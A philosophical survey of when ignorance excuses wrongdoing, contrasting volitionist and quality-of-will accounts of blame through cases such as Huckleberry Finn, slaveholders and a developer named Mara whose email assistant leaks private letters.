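Zimmerman and Levy think that people rarely commit akratic benighting acts, in which a person has a chance to take a precaution against ignorance, judges that she ought to take it, and decides not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Levy supports this claim with empirical work. If such acts are rare, most people who do wrong out of ignorance are blameless, and many everyday judgments of blame are false. Rudy, who rejects volitionism, also assumes that very little wrongdoing is akratic, because people so readily rationalise what they do, but he acknowledges that this is an empirical question.

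Whether someone made a choice they knew was wrong may depend on the setting. A surgeon who forgets to check a chart may never have had the duty in mind. A developer's company may make her confirm in writing, just before a release, that she has tested for leaks. If she signs without having run the test, she may well know that she is doing wrong. But people also sign forms without reading them, so the signature alone would not show what she was thinking.

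Rosen thinks that even if akratic acts were common, we could never be confident that a particular act was akratic or resulted from one. Harman notes that this is an additional premise. One could accept that blame requires an akratic act and still think we sometimes know that one has occurred.

Rosen's reason is that we have little access to other people's minds, or even our own, and that other failings look very much like akrasia. Someone may judge that she ought to do one thing, then lose confidence when the time comes and persuade herself that the alternative is just as reasonable. Rosen calls this ordinary weakness of will. A person in this state no longer thinks she is doing wrong, so she is acting from ignorance. Someone may also fail to recall what she knows at the crucial moment.

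Suppose investigators find a message in which Mara tells a friend, an hour before the launch, that releasing the assistant is wrong and that she is going to do it anyway. This would be about the strongest evidence they could find that she knowingly did wrong. Rosen could still say that she might have convinced herself during that hour that the release was acceptable.

FitzPatrick thinks that Rosen exaggerates the difficulty. He describes eating a large bowl of ice cream while knowing that, given his cholesterol, he shouldn't. People often feel guilty or ashamed as they act, which is good but not conclusive evidence that they believe they are doing wrong. Someone may feel ashamed of something she doesn't really think is wrong, or guilty because she believes that every option open to her is wrong. Robison (2017), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, accepts Rosen's claim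 that blame requires akrasia, but argues that Rosen's doubts depend on a much more general scepticism, which would also affect judgments of praise.

FitzPatrick is more convincing about how people know their own minds than about how outsiders know them. But blaming someone doesn't require certainty, and in version 1 a message from the hour before the launch would seem to be enough evidence. His reply doesn't help with versions 2 to 4, where there may be no akratic act to find. FitzPatrick regards this as the deeper problem.

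Volitionists also disagree about how sceptical to be about moral responsibility. Rudy says that Rosen and Levy accept a general scepticism and Zimmerman does not. Levy goes furthest, arguing that even people who seem to act akratically are not blameworthy, because they are acting from some ignorance, or not acting freely, or because luck undermines their responsibility. On that view, Mara would not be blameworthy even in version 1.

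### Why volitionists accept these results

The volitionists' main defence is that it is unfair to blame people who had no reason, as they saw it, to act otherwise. Levy holds that we can reasonably expect a person to do only what she could decide to do by reasoning, and she can't reason from considerations she is unaware of. In *Culpable ignorance*, Levy (2016) applies this to learning, arguing that we can reasonably expect someone to take an opportunity to learn more only if she judges that she ought to. In version 3, Mara would not have run the test even if she had reasoned perfectly from everything in her mind.

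Rosen makes the point with an American father in 1952 who saves to send his sons to college and does nothing comparable for his daughters. He grew up assuming that this is how one treats sons and daughters, and everyone he takes seriously shares that assumption. Rosen says the father treats his daughters unfairly. But he also says the father would have had to invent a new moral sensibility for himself to see a reason to act differently, and that it is unreasonable to blame him for not doing so.

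He still owes his daughters something. Rosen thinks that when they reproach him, it would be unseemly for him to do anything but apologise and make amends if he can. A volitionist could likewise say that Mara ought to apologise to her customers and repair what she can, even if she is blameless. But Rosen also says that someone harmed by a blameless person is morally obliged to forgive. The customer whose letters to her doctor reached a plumber would therefore have to give up her resentment, even in version 2, where Mara did not care what happened to that customer.

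The appeal to fairness is hardest to accept in version 2, where Mara saw no reason to ask only because she didn't care. Rosen's answer is in the rest of Bonnie's story. A virus changed her brain and turned her from an ordinary, decent person into a selfish one. She caught it through no fault of her own, and she has since thought hard about the arguments for caring about others and honestly found them unconvincing. Rosen suggests that the ordinary causes of bad character are like the virus, because they too work independently of a person's will. He admits that he has only asserted this, and it is easy to doubt, since someone who became indifferent gradually may have had many chances to notice.

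Critics also question whether fairness requires akrasia. *On Culpable Ignorance and Akrasia* (2014) argues that a person can be rationally capable of meeting a demand to inform herself even if she doesn't judge that she ought to. Quality-of-will theorists deny that blame depends on what we could fairly have demanded of her. Rudy concedes that he has no decisive argument against the volitionist conception of control. He offers a different account of what a person controls to people who want to keep at least some of their ordinary judgments of blame.

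## Whether a suspicion or a careless habit of mind is enough

Volitionists excuse a developer unless, at some point, she did something she consciously believed was wrong. Their critics propose weaker conditions for blame. It may be enough that she knew better but did not have it in mind when she acted, or that she merely suspected something was wrong. Some philosophers go further and blame people for careless or arrogant thinking, whether or not they notice it in themselves.

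### Beliefs that are not in mind

Philosophers call a belief occurrent while someone is consciously thinking it, and dispositional while she holds it without thinking it. Ishtiyaque Haji describes Tara, who drinks her third gin and tonic without thinking about whether it is wrong to get drunk, though she believes it is. He thinks she may be to blame. *Ignorancia culpable* (González-Martín, 2022) quotes a similar case from Rik Peels. A babysitter learns that four-year-old Sarah is severely allergic to milk, forgets, and an hour later gives her a glass. Peels thinks the babysitter is obviously to blame, because he still believed he shouldn't give Sarah milk.

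Zimmerman would disagree, because the belief was not in the babysitter's mind at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the critics' reply with someone who goes to the park for a break from work. He also believes that the park is nice and that his friends often go there, and these beliefs may influence his decision even though he isn't thinking about them. Haji also appeals to self-deception. Susan wants to fit in with friends who think nobody has to pay taxes, so she persuades herself that they are right, although deep down she still believes it is wrong not to pay. If she then doesn't pay, she seems to be acting despite that belief.

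Another objection to Zimmerman is that his view could let people avoid blame by not thinking about whether they are doing wrong. Volitionists can partly answer this, since someone who avoids the question because she knows what the answer would be may be acting against her own judgment. Zimmerman also seems to allow an exception for people who do wrong deliberately but out of habit.

The examples of the park and the taxes show that a belief can influence us when we are not thinking about it. They don't help with the babysitter, whose belief about the milk had no influence at all. If it had, he would have put the milk back. Peels's side can therefore either require the belief to play some part in what the person did, which excuses the babysitter, or say that merely having the belief is enough, in which case they need some other reason for blaming him.

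One possible reason is that the belief would normally have come to mind in that situation, so it was fair to expect him to remember. Levy rejected this in 2009, but by 2014 he accepted that a belief need not be conscious.

In version 3, where Mara is overloaded and the question doesn't occur to her, she is much like the babysitter. She has asked such questions on earlier projects, so she presumably believes that developers ought to ask them, and Peels would probably blame her. In version 2, where she cares only about the launch, it is harder to tell what she believes. If asked whether it was all right to ignore what might happen to customers' letters, she might answer "of course not", but she might be working that out on the spot, so her answer wouldn't show that she had believed it all along. In version 4 she sincerely thinks that such harms are not her concern, so she has no such belief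 unless, like Susan, she has talked herself out of it.

González-Martín uses dispositional beliefs to blame engineers. He imagines two engineers studying police drones that learn by watching human officers. One studies how the drones pick up human behaviour and the other studies police misconduct. Their combined results would show that the drones may learn to do wrong, but neither shares their findings with the other. The drones learn racist behaviour and attack a group of African Americans. González-Martín argues that the engineers are jointly to blame because they may well believe, without thinking of it, that technology like theirs often does harm when nobody investigates it carefully.

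This belief is much vaguer than the babysitter's. He knew that milk was dangerous for Sarah, whereas the engineers knew only that their kind of work can go wrong. Nearly all developers believe that, and it gives them a reason to look into the risks, but it doesn't show that they believed a particular omission was wrong.

### Suspecting that something may be wrong

Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, points out that some ignorant people know they are ignorant. His example is Douglas, who tries hard to work out whether pigs have a moral status that would make it wrong to kill one for dinner, and can't decide. He has plenty of other food he would enjoy, but he likes pork, so he kills a pig. Suppose pigs do have this status. Guerrero thinks Douglas is not to blame for his ignorance, because he made a reasonable effort, but is to blame for killing the pig. If so, volitionists are wrong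 that blame for an ignorant act always depends on blame for the ignorance.

Guerrero's principle is that someone who knows she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status is blameworthy for killing it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. He means this exception to apply when she thinks she has decisive moral reason to kill it. Otherwise she is blameworthy even if the organism turns out not to matter morally, just as someone who drives recklessly through a junction is blameworthy even if it happens to be empty.

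Volitionists could reply that a person who sees she may be doing something terrible for a trivial reason already believes she shouldn't do it. But Douglas may never have asked himself whether it is all right to act while unsure. Guerrero also considers a narrower claim on Rosen's behalf, that ignorance excuses only people who do not know they are ignorant. He concedes that this may be true, but it would still mean that ignorance excuses fewer people than Rosen thought.

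Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless apply a similar idea to forgetting. They hold that someone can be to blame for a wrong she does unknowingly if she was earlier aware of doing something that risked making her forget what mattered. She need not have believed that taking the risk was wrong. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) begins with a similar case, in which a lifeguard leaves her training early to smoke, knowing that she may miss something important. She misses the special procedure for resuscitating infants, and an infant dies whom it would have saved. A volitionist would need to know whether she thought she ought to stay, while someone who thinks awareness of risk is enough would give more weight to the fact that she knew she might miss something important.

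Philip Robichaud thinks blame requires even less. Few drivers believe they must check their brake lights before every journey, but a driver may think it would be good to check. Robichaud calls this a sufficient but non-decisive reason, meaning that checking would be rational, but so would not checking. If the driver doesn't check and someone dies because the lights fail, Robichaud thinks the driver can be to blame, because he could rationally have checked and it was reasonable to expect him to.

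Levy replied in 2016 that this leaves too much to chance. If a person's reasons allow her either to check or not to check, something trivial, such as her mood, will determine which she does, and we can't reasonably expect her to do what she would do only by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on some theories of free will, a person is most in control when she is torn between conflicting reasons. But these theories are controversial, so Robichaud may not want his argument to depend on one of them.

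A more straightforward worry comes from Rosen, who thinks it is unfair to blame someone for doing what, through no fault of her own, she thinks she is entitled to do. A driver who believes that checking would be good but optional thinks he is entitled not to check. Robichaud's view is more persuasive where people are to blame for setting their standards too low, but then we have to explain why they are to blame for that.

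In version 1, Mara thinks she may be missing something that will hurt her customers, so she would be to blame for releasing the assistant even if she had never concluded it was wrong. In version 3, whether she is to blame depends on whether she realised how overloaded she was. If she took on extra work knowing she would probably start to overlook things, Nelkin and Rickless could blame her, whereas volitionists would blame her only if she also believed she shouldn't take it on. In versions 2 and 4 she suspects nothing.

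Guerrero has a separate argument that applies even to people who suspect nothing. Suppose Jack and Jill each want to know whether anyone lives in an abandoned house, Jack because he is counting the town's residents and Jill because she is about to demolish it. Jack can just knock and shout, but Jill ought to look in every room. Even if Jill had never wondered whether someone was inside, her ignorance would be no excuse. Guerrero thinks that how much a person must find out depends on how serious the act is, even if she doesn't realise that it is serious. He would therefore probably blame Mara in version 2, because she is giving software access to people's private letters. Volitionists would reply that he has assumed what they deny, that Jill can be to blame for failing in a duty she wasn't thinking about.

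He does set a limit, using the case of Clint, who turns on his kitchen light with one of two switches and, by some obscure mechanism, gives two people in New York heart attacks. It was reasonable for Clint never to have considered this. In version 5, Mara tests carefully and nobody has foreseen the failure, so her position is close to Clint's.

### Whether uncertainty condemns every release

Suppose Mara tests the assistant thoroughly but writes in her notes that nobody can say for certain how the model behind it will behave. She now knows that she doesn't know whether it will hurt someone. If that were enough to make her blameworthy, anyone who released such a system without a weighty moral reason would be to blame.

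Guerrero faces the same problem with driving. Nobody knows for certain that they won't hit someone on the way to work, so a principle of "Don't Know, Don't Drive" seems to rule out most ordinary journeys. He suggests that the principle might apply only to people who are fairly uncertain, for example less than 0.8 confident that no harm will result. But this can't be right as a general threshold, because it would exempt a driver who thought she had a one in ten chance of hitting someone, and she plainly shouldn't drive.

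What the threshold implies also depends on whether we ask about harm to each customer or to anyone at all. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 customers and each has a one in 10,000 chance of a leak, independently of the others. Mara can be 99.99% confident that any given customer will be safe, yet she should expect about ten leaks, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. If she has to be confident that nobody will be hurt, she can hardly release anything that many people use, but if she only has to be confident about each customer, she can release almost anything.

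Guerrero's discussion of Jill is more useful here. Mara's uncertainty gives her a reason to run more tests, limit which messages the assistant can open, and try it with a few customers first. If she knows this and skips these steps to save time, she knowingly takes a risk she could have avoided, and the fact that all models are unpredictable is no defence. If she does what she can and only a small chance of modest harm is left, she is more like an ordinary careful driver.

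Careful testing isn't always enough, though. Douglas had thought as hard as anyone could ask, and Guerrero still blames him because he could have eaten something else. Similarly, a developer who sees a substantial chance that her model will help someone kill many people can't defend releasing it by saying she ran every available test, because she could have chosen not to release it. On Guerrero's principle, she would need to believe that she had a decisive moral reason to release it, not just a commercial one, and to have made a reasonable effort to find out whether that was true.

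However, it would be strange if admitting uncertainty made a developer blameworthy. In version 5, Mara concludes from her tests that the assistant is safe. An equally careful but more modest developer might say that the tests could have missed something, and so come closer to Douglas's position. A developer too sure of himself to run any tests would have no doubts at all. Guerrero can still blame him for not finding out, as he blames Jill, and other philosophers blame him for his overconfidence.

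### Careless and arrogant thinking

James Montmarquet holds that people can be directly to blame for forming beliefs carelessly. He discusses a case of Zimmerman's in which Perry finds Doris trapped in a burning car after a crash. Afraid that the car will explode, Perry drags her out, which paralyses her. He never considered that he might do more harm than good. Zimmerman admits that it is natural to call Perry careless or inattentive, but thinks he is to blame for this only if he knew he was being careless. Montmarquet thinks the carelessness is enough. He says we expect people to be open to the truth, including the possibility that they aren't open enough. Someone may be to blame for failing to see that he should be more careful.

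William FitzPatrick gives the example of Mr Potter, a powerful businessman who thinks his ruthless practices are "permissibly aggressive". FitzPatrick agrees with volitionists that Potter is to blame for these practices only if he is to blame for not knowing they are wrong. But he thinks Potter is to blame for not knowing if Potter could reasonably have been expected to find out, given his abilities and social surroundings, and failed to because of vices such as arrogance, dogmatism or incuriosity. Potter need not have realised he was being arrogant. Cloos (2018), in *Responsibility Beyond Belief*, also argues that people can be to blame for acts of vice that they do not see as vices.

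Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect this of Potter, because reasoning from what he already believes would not lead him to it. Potter thinks challenges to his practices are irrelevant. Levy agrees that this is arrogant, but Potter doesn't see it that way, so he could reason perfectly well and still ignore them.

In 2017 FitzPatrick answered that, if this is so, we should look at Potter's earlier choices. Potter may have become arrogant through choices that he could reasonably have been expected not to make, and if he is to blame for those choices, he is to blame for what followed. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this will not satisfy volitionists, who will ask whether Potter knew that the earlier choices were wrong. FitzPatrick's answer also makes blame depend on facts about Potter's youth that we may never discover. Montmarquet avoids both problems, but only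 by rejecting Levy's idea of what we can reasonably expect of people.

Neither FitzPatrick nor Montmarquet has to show that Potter is unable to see his faults. Arrogant people often have moments of doubt. If a challenge once worried Potter and he put it out of his mind, he had a reason he could have acted on, even by Levy's standard. Levy's objection is strongest when Potter has never had any doubts. If Levy is right, the most complete arrogance gives the best excuse, and many people will think this counts against his view.

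Suppose Victor is building an email assistant like Mara's and thinks that people who work on AI safety are failed engineers. A colleague sends him a report about assistants that leaked private mail. He deletes it unread, sure that his own system is better made. Volitionists would excuse him unless his ignorance resulted from an earlier choice that he knew was wrong. Montmarquet would blame him for closing his mind. FitzPatrick would blame him for deleting the report if he could reasonably have been expected to read it. Levy would say that, from Victor's point of view, reading it made no more sense than reading an advertisement.

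Dismissing safety work isn't always a vice. A developer who has read several such reports and found that they didn't apply to her system may reasonably skip the next one. Victor is arrogant because he rejects the report based on who wrote it, without finding out what it says. We could also ask whether he would have read an equally good report that praised his system.

It is less clear what Montmarquet and FitzPatrick should say about Mara in version 3. FitzPatrick seems to treat vices as lasting traits, and Mara is usually careful, so he has no obvious reason to blame her. Montmarquet may think a momentary lack of care is enough, but he is concerned with carelessly formed beliefs, and here she formed none. In version 4 she may be incurious, or she may have learned from everyone around her that there was nothing to ask about. In version 5 she shows no vice.

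In version 2 she does seem incurious, and FitzPatrick could blame her if she could reasonably have been expected to ask what might happen to customers' letters. But she may be very curious about everything that affects the launch. If so, the problem is less that she thinks badly than that she doesn't care enough about her customers to think about them.

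## Looking for a lack of concern

When a developer does wrong because she doesn't care about other people, volitionists still search her past for a choice she knew was wrong. Quality-of-will theorists think they don't need to, because her lack of concern makes her directly blameworthy, however it arose. They developed this view mainly for people who know what they are doing to others but don't see that it is wrong. Version 4 of Mara's story, in which she thinks her customers' safety is not a developer's concern, is therefore the best case for testing it.

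### What resentment responds to

The idea comes from P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that blame responds to the quality of a person's will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that her conduct shows. If a friend sends your private letter to a stranger by pressing the wrong key, she harms you as much as if she had sent it to humiliate you, but you would hardly resent her in the same way. Mason (2015) explains in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness* that Strawson recognised two kinds of excuse. Some excuses show that the person bore no ill will, as pressing the wrong key does. Others show that she is not someone we can sensibly resent, perhaps because she is deranged. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards her, which can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment.

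Matthew Talbert applies this to ignorance by asking what a wrongdoer has to know for her act to express the attitudes that make blame appropriate. He says she usually has to know what she is doing and what is likely to result, but not that it is wrong. A man who beats his slave shows how little the slave's interests matter to him, even if he has never wondered whether slavery is wrong.

### Huckleberry Finn

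Nomy Arpaly's main example is Huck, the hero of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck travels with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner and that he ought to turn Jim in, but he doesn't do it when he has an easy chance. On Arpaly's reading, Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, although he could not recognize this as his reason.

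Arpaly's explanation depends on a distinction between two ways of caring about morality. A person might want to do whatever is right, which philosophers call caring about morality *de dicto*. Or they might care *de re*, about the things that in fact matter, such as keeping promises and not hurting people, whether or not they think of these as moral matters. Huck acts on his concern for Jim against his own idea of what is right. Arpaly thinks blame works in the same way, so someone who doesn't care about other people's suffering can deserve blame for hurting them despite sincerely believing that this isn't wrong.

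Some philosophers reject this verdict on Huck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paulina Sliwa argues that we ordinarily praise people only for doing the right thing intentionally. Huck intentionally helps Jim, and helping Jim is right, but Sliwa thinks he can't intentionally do the right thing without knowing what the right thing is. Zimmerman goes further and holds that Huck is blameworthy because he believes he is doing wrong.

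Sliwa's argument is less persuasive about blame. Someone who knowingly hurts a stranger hurts him intentionally, whether or not she knows it is wrong, and the stranger's complaint is that she hurt him. The encyclopedia presents Sliwa's argument as support for the claim that blame also requires moral knowledge. Harman, commenting on earlier work by Sliwa, doubts that Sliwa would make that claim.

### Harman's case against the slaveholder

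Rosen excuses the ancient slaveholder because he thinks an honest moral mistake excuses people just as an honest factual mistake does. Harman replies that Anne, who poisons Bill because she mistakes cyanide for sugar, could be innocent either because she doesn't know she is poisoning him or because she doesn't know she is doing wrong. Her ignorance of the poison is enough to explain her innocence, so her case supports only the principle that ignorance can excuse someone who doesn't know the facts that make her act wrong. Rosen needs the stronger principle that ignorance can also excuse someone who knows those facts but doesn't see that they make the act wrong.

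The slaveholder does know the facts. In the version Harman discusses, he owns people whom soldiers captured in battle. He doesn't think they are inferior to him, and he agrees that it is awful to be a slave. Harman thinks he is to blame because he knows that he is enslaving people, whereas Anne knew nothing about her act that counted against it.

This removes one reason for accepting Rosen's verdict but doesn't prove the opposite. Harman says that she has not argued independently for her own view, which rests on the judgment that people like the slaveholder are plainly to blame. Rosen can reject that judgment without defending the slaveholder's character. In a passage that Mason quotes, he accepts that an objectionable attitude to others often consists of moral ignorance, that is, of not seeing what one owes them. He denies that such an attitude is enough for blame. Describing the slaveholder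 more fully won't settle this disagreement.

Quality-of-will theorists also disagree among themselves about people like the ancient slaveholder. Mason reports that Arpaly excuses a boy who grows up in an isolated, sexist community and has no evidence against what everyone tells him, because on her view a false moral belief shows a bad will only if the person has ignored evidence. Harman answers that ordinary life gives everyone a lot of evidence about how to treat people. Even if the slaveholder's belief were justified, she would still blame him and say that he had the bad luck to become a bad person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Gunnar Björnsson thinks the ancient slaveholder is less blameworthy than a slaveholder today would be, because it was harder for him to care as he should.

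### False beliefs as a way of caring too little

Harman extends Arpaly's view from actions to beliefs. She says that believing an act is wrong because it hurts someone is one way of caring about that hurt. Someone who knows about the hurt and still believes that the act is permissible may therefore be caring too little. In one of her examples, a member of a Mafia family kills a shop owner who won't pay for "protection". He has thought about morality a reasonable amount and believes that loyalty to his family makes the killing right. Harman blames him for the killing because he was not moved enough by the fact that his victim was innocent and would die. She also blames him for his belief, because holding it is a way of caring too little about the shop owner's life.

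Harman doesn't trace the blame for the killing back to the blame for the belief. The killer deserves both for similar reasons. Someone can also deserve blame for a belief but not for an act. For example, Harman praises Huck for protecting Jim but blames him for believing that he shouldn't.

On her account, some false moral beliefs are blameless. A false moral belief that results only from a blameless mistake about the facts doesn't show that the person cares too little. People also don't have to hold true beliefs about moral questions that have no bearing on what they do.

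These philosophers reject most of the volitionists' argument, to varying extents. Arpaly, Harman and Talbert all deny that blame requires a conscious belief that the act is wrong. Harman and Talbert still require the person to know the facts that make it wrong, but Arpaly does not require her to be aware of them. All three deny that moral ignorance excuses people in the way factual ignorance does, or that blame for a morally ignorant act has to come from blame for the ignorance. Harman does think the act is blameworthy only if the belief behind it is too, but she is the clearest opponent of the claim that people are to blame for their ignorance only through an earlier benighting act. Arpaly, as Mason reads her, thinks we are responsible primarily for what we do.

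### Mara's belief that it is none of her business

Suppose that Mara in version 4 knows that software with access to people's letters can hurt them if it goes wrong, but sincerely thinks that developers need not care about this.

To blame her, volitionists would need to find an earlier choice that she knew was wrong. Talbert and Harman could blame her for the release itself, because she knew that it might expose her customers to harm and this made no difference to her. Harman could also blame her for believing that her customers' injuries are no concern of hers, because to believe this is to care too little about them.

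This direct blame is for taking a risk with other people's letters. Whether she is also to blame for sending them to the plumber depends on how specific her foresight had to be. If she had no idea that anyone could be hurt, her ignorance is factual and needs different treatment.

It also matters why she thinks the harm is none of her business. Suppose a contractor has falsely assured her that it checks every product for leaks before release. Her belief that she needn't ask would rest on a factual mistake, and Harman's exception would cover her if the mistake was blameless. But if she would have launched even if she had learned that nobody was checking, the assurance does little to explain her conduct.

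Many people will still think she is less to blame than Mara in version 1, who releases the assistant believing that this is wrong. Harman denies that people who knowingly do wrong are always more to blame. She imagines Kurt, who campaigns against same-sex marriage because he thinks it is wrong, and Louis, who campaigns just as hard against it for money, knowing his cause is unjust. Mark, who cannot marry his partner as a result, can resent both men for ignoring what they are doing to him. He can also resent Kurt for thinking Mark's relationship is worth less than other people's. Harman concludes that Kurt is more to blame.

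That conclusion does not carry over easily to Mara. Kurt's belief demeans Mark, but Mara could be mistaken about what a developer's job includes without demeaning her customers. If she thinks that their letters don't matter, her customers have the same extra reason to resent her that Mark has to resent Kurt. If she thinks only that guarding the letters is someone else's job, they probably don't.

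### Whether such blame is fair

Rosen and Levy's charge of unfairness applies to this kind of blame too. Talbert accepts that a morally ignorant person may have been unable to reason her way to the right act, but he denies that this makes blaming her unfair. Her conduct may still express "the contemptuous judgment that certain others do not merit consideration", and he sees nothing unfair in blaming someone who has knowingly and deliberately harmed us.

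Talbert's reply is most convincing about people like the slaveholder. In version 4, Mara does not intend to harm anyone and knows only that harm is possible. Her customers could still say that she treated their safety as something she could ignore, but carelessness about a risk is a weaker sign of contempt than deliberate cruelty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, FitzPatrick and Levy raise a further objection. They think a blameworthy person deserves harsh treatment partly because others could reasonably have expected her to do better. If Talbert gives up that requirement, he seems to lose the connection between being blameworthy and deserving anything. He could answer that a person deserves resentment for the attitude she has shown, but FitzPatrick and Levy would then ask why, if she could not have been expected to have a better attitude.

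The two sides reach another standoff here because they start from different ideas of what responsibility is. Mason notes that Rosen admitted in 2008 that he had no decisive argument against judging people by their quality of will. Levy has moved some way towards his opponents, since by 2014 he was emphasising awareness of the facts that give an act its moral significance, an awareness the slaveholder has.

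A related objection is that the moral views a person grows up with are a matter of luck. Harman replies that luck affects blame in other ways too. A drunk driver who kills a child is, she thinks, more blameworthy than an equally drunk driver who meets nobody on the road. Zimmerman would not accept this comparison, since he holds that the driver who kills is to blame for more things but is no more blameworthy. Harman also points out that someone who faces a painful choice and takes the selfish option is to blame for it, even if a luckier person with the same character never has to choose. This example is harder to reject, since even volitionists blame people only for the choices they happen to face.

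### Conscientious people who get it wrong

The people in these examples are mostly slaveholders, killers and bigots, which makes it easier to think that they care too little. But people who try hard to do right also make moral mistakes. Harman describes a businessman whose brother criticises his ruthless practices. The criticism bothers him, so he discusses it at length with his brother and others, and concludes that companies serve everyone best by maximising profit. A developer could go through the same process before deciding that early users of her product must look after themselves.

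FitzPatrick thinks careful people go wrong only in hard cases, and that business ethics is not a hard case. Harman disagrees because she thinks most moral questions are hard enough for careful people to get wrong, but she still blames the businessman. She also rejects a compromise that would excuse people whose false moral beliefs are justified. Some Mafia members may have been persuaded by clever arguments or by everyone they trust, and she thinks they are still to blame for their killings.

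Jan Willem Wieland thinks the moral truth is sometimes not accessible enough for this. According to Miller's *Can Morally Ignorant Agents Care Enough?*, Wieland suggests that someone may show good will by seriously trying to find out whether her act is wrong, even if she fails. Wieland also argues that moral ignorance need not show ill will. His example is Cleo, who keeps two slaves. She has seriously considered whether this is wrong and sympathises with their suffering, but in her limited social surroundings she concludes that it is permissible.

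Miller is not convinced that Cleo cares enough, because a person can feel sympathy for a caged animal and still keep it in the cage. He thinks Clark's case is clearer. Clark works at a bottling plant where a machine breaks down through no fault of his. He fixes it, and nobody will know unless he reports it. If he does, his manager will probably cut his overtime, and Clark won't be able to pay for the dental work his children need for their toothaches. He agonises over this, but he believes one must always be forthcoming with the truth, so he tells the manager. Miller assumes this is the wrong choice, and that Clark has thought about it as carefully as anyone could ask.

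Miller then imagines Mark, a father in the same position who cares about his children exactly as much as Clark does. Mark cares less about telling the truth, so he keeps quiet. If Mark cares enough about his children, Clark does too. Clark's mistake is caring too much about honesty. On the quality-of-will theorists' own account, Clark is therefore blameless, and Miller concludes that moral ignorance sometimes excuses.

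Harman could reply that caring enough about something means caring about it more than about less important things. Miller answers with the example of Kairah, who gives much of her time and money to the poor but spends the last of her pay on a trinket for a friend instead of a meal for a starving person outside the shop. He thinks she cares too much about pleasing her friends, not too little about the poor, though the starving person might reasonably disagree. Miller accepts that caring enough sometimes means caring more, and that we should, for example, care more about other people's freedom than about our own wealth. He tentatively suggests limiting the excuse to people who misjudge the relative weight of genuine moral considerations that do not differ vastly in importance.

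Even with that limit, Clark's case improves on the standoffs because it shows that someone can accept the quality-of-will account of blame and still excuse some morally ignorant people.

The excuse might cover Mara in the variant where she skips the test because she thinks her customers will be safer if her assistant reaches them before a careless rival's. If she had the facts right, cared about their privacy as much as anyone could ask, and her only mistake was giving too much weight to the value of being first, she would be like Clark. The excuse would not cover her in version 4, where she never weighs her customers' safety against anything. Miller says someone who judges an important moral consideration to be irrelevant does care too little about it.

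### Mason's two kinds of blame

Mason thinks volitionists and quality-of-will theorists describe different kinds of blameworthiness. A person is blameworthy in the ordinary way if she knows, at some level, that she is doing wrong. She may half suppress this knowledge, like a newspaper editor who demands a story and asks not to be told whether anyone hacked a phone to get it. Sincerely ignorant people can't be blameworthy in this way, but Mason calls them objectively blameworthy if their attitudes are bad. We condemn them and keep our distance, but we don't make the demand for amends that ordinary blame implies, because they don't share the values we would appeal to.

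She criticises Harman for moving too quickly from the claim that the slaveholder could have believed the truth to the claim that he is to blame for not believing it. She argues that blame requires a connection between his ignorance and his will. Harman has since clarified that she blames people because the false belief is itself an attitude of caring too little, not because they could have believed otherwise.

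On Mason's account, objective blame weakens when we learn that someone's upbringing damaged her. Mason uses Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, whose father, a dictator, raised him to admire and imitate his cruelty. We condemn the father without reservation, but we come to see JoJo partly as a product of his surroundings. Mason thinks the ancient slaveholders deserve ordinary blame for wrongs they half recognised and objective blame for others, and that to some extent they too were products of their time.

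If Mara in version 4 has a suppressed suspicion that her customers' safety is her responsibility, Mason would blame her in the ordinary way. If she has no such suspicion, his view implies that her customers could condemn her attitude but would have no shared values to appeal to. That seems wrong, because she may agree with them about nearly everything except what a developer's job includes.

Making objective blame depend on a person's history also raises a problem. Mason says that objective blame keeps its full force only while someone's badness remains unexplained, and that discovering a genetic cause would weaken it as a terrible childhood does. But every bad character has some cause, so our blame of someone would depend on how much we had found out about her. Mason answers that only histories that damage a person as a moral agent count, and leaves a full defence of that claim for another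 time.

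## When not asking shows a lack of concern

Mara's mistake in version 4 is at least partly moral. In version 2 her ignorance is factual. She doesn't know what the assistant might do with private messages because she never wonders about it. Quality-of-will theorists generally accept that factual ignorance can excuse people, but Mara's seems to come from not caring.

Hartford (2019), in *Moral and Factual Ignorance*, suggests how to fit these two ideas together. Ned is travelling in a country where service staff live on tips. The service is excellent, but he never tips, because he has only lived where a tip would be an insult. Not tipping would normally show that he was rude and inconsiderate. A volitionist excuses him because he never consciously neglected a duty to find out about local customs. Hartford argues that quality-of-will theorists have no reason to adopt that explanation. On their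 view, Ned's ignorance excuses him because it shows that he was not inconsiderate. It would not excuse him if he had never wondered how the staff made a living because he thought them beneath his notice.

Hartford adds that opponents of volitionism often write as if factual ignorance excuses anyone who has met her duties to gather information. For a quality-of-will theorist, this is only a rough guide, because a person can meet those duties and still believe something false out of prejudice or self-interest. For example, a developer might complete every item on her company's safety checklist while hoping to find nothing.

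### Whether she has to know what makes the act wrong

Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, holds that ignorance of an act's circumstances and consequences often undermines blame. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies this to an example of Neil Levy's. Suppose walking on plants is wrong because it makes them suffer, but you don't know they can suffer. Talbert thinks you are not to blame for walking on them, because doing so expresses no judgment about how much their suffering matters. If you learn that plants suffer and keep walking on them, you lose this excuse, even if you think walking on them is permissible.

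Talbert's discussion of Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman whom FitzPatrick also discusses, shows why this matters for Mara. Potter keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid, hoping to see George ruined and prosecuted. George can justify his resentment by pointing to what Potter willingly did to him, whether or not Potter thought it was permissible. Mara's customers can't justify resentment this way in version 2, because she did not willingly expose their letters. It never occurred to her that the assistant might expose them.

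Someone who agrees with Talbert could look for something else that she knew. She knew she was giving software access to private letters, but she also knows this in version 5, where she is careful, so giving access can't be enough to make the release wrong. A more promising candidate is that she gave the software access without finding out what it would do. If she was aware of that, Talbert could blame her for it. But the question never came up, so she may not have noticed leaving it unanswered.

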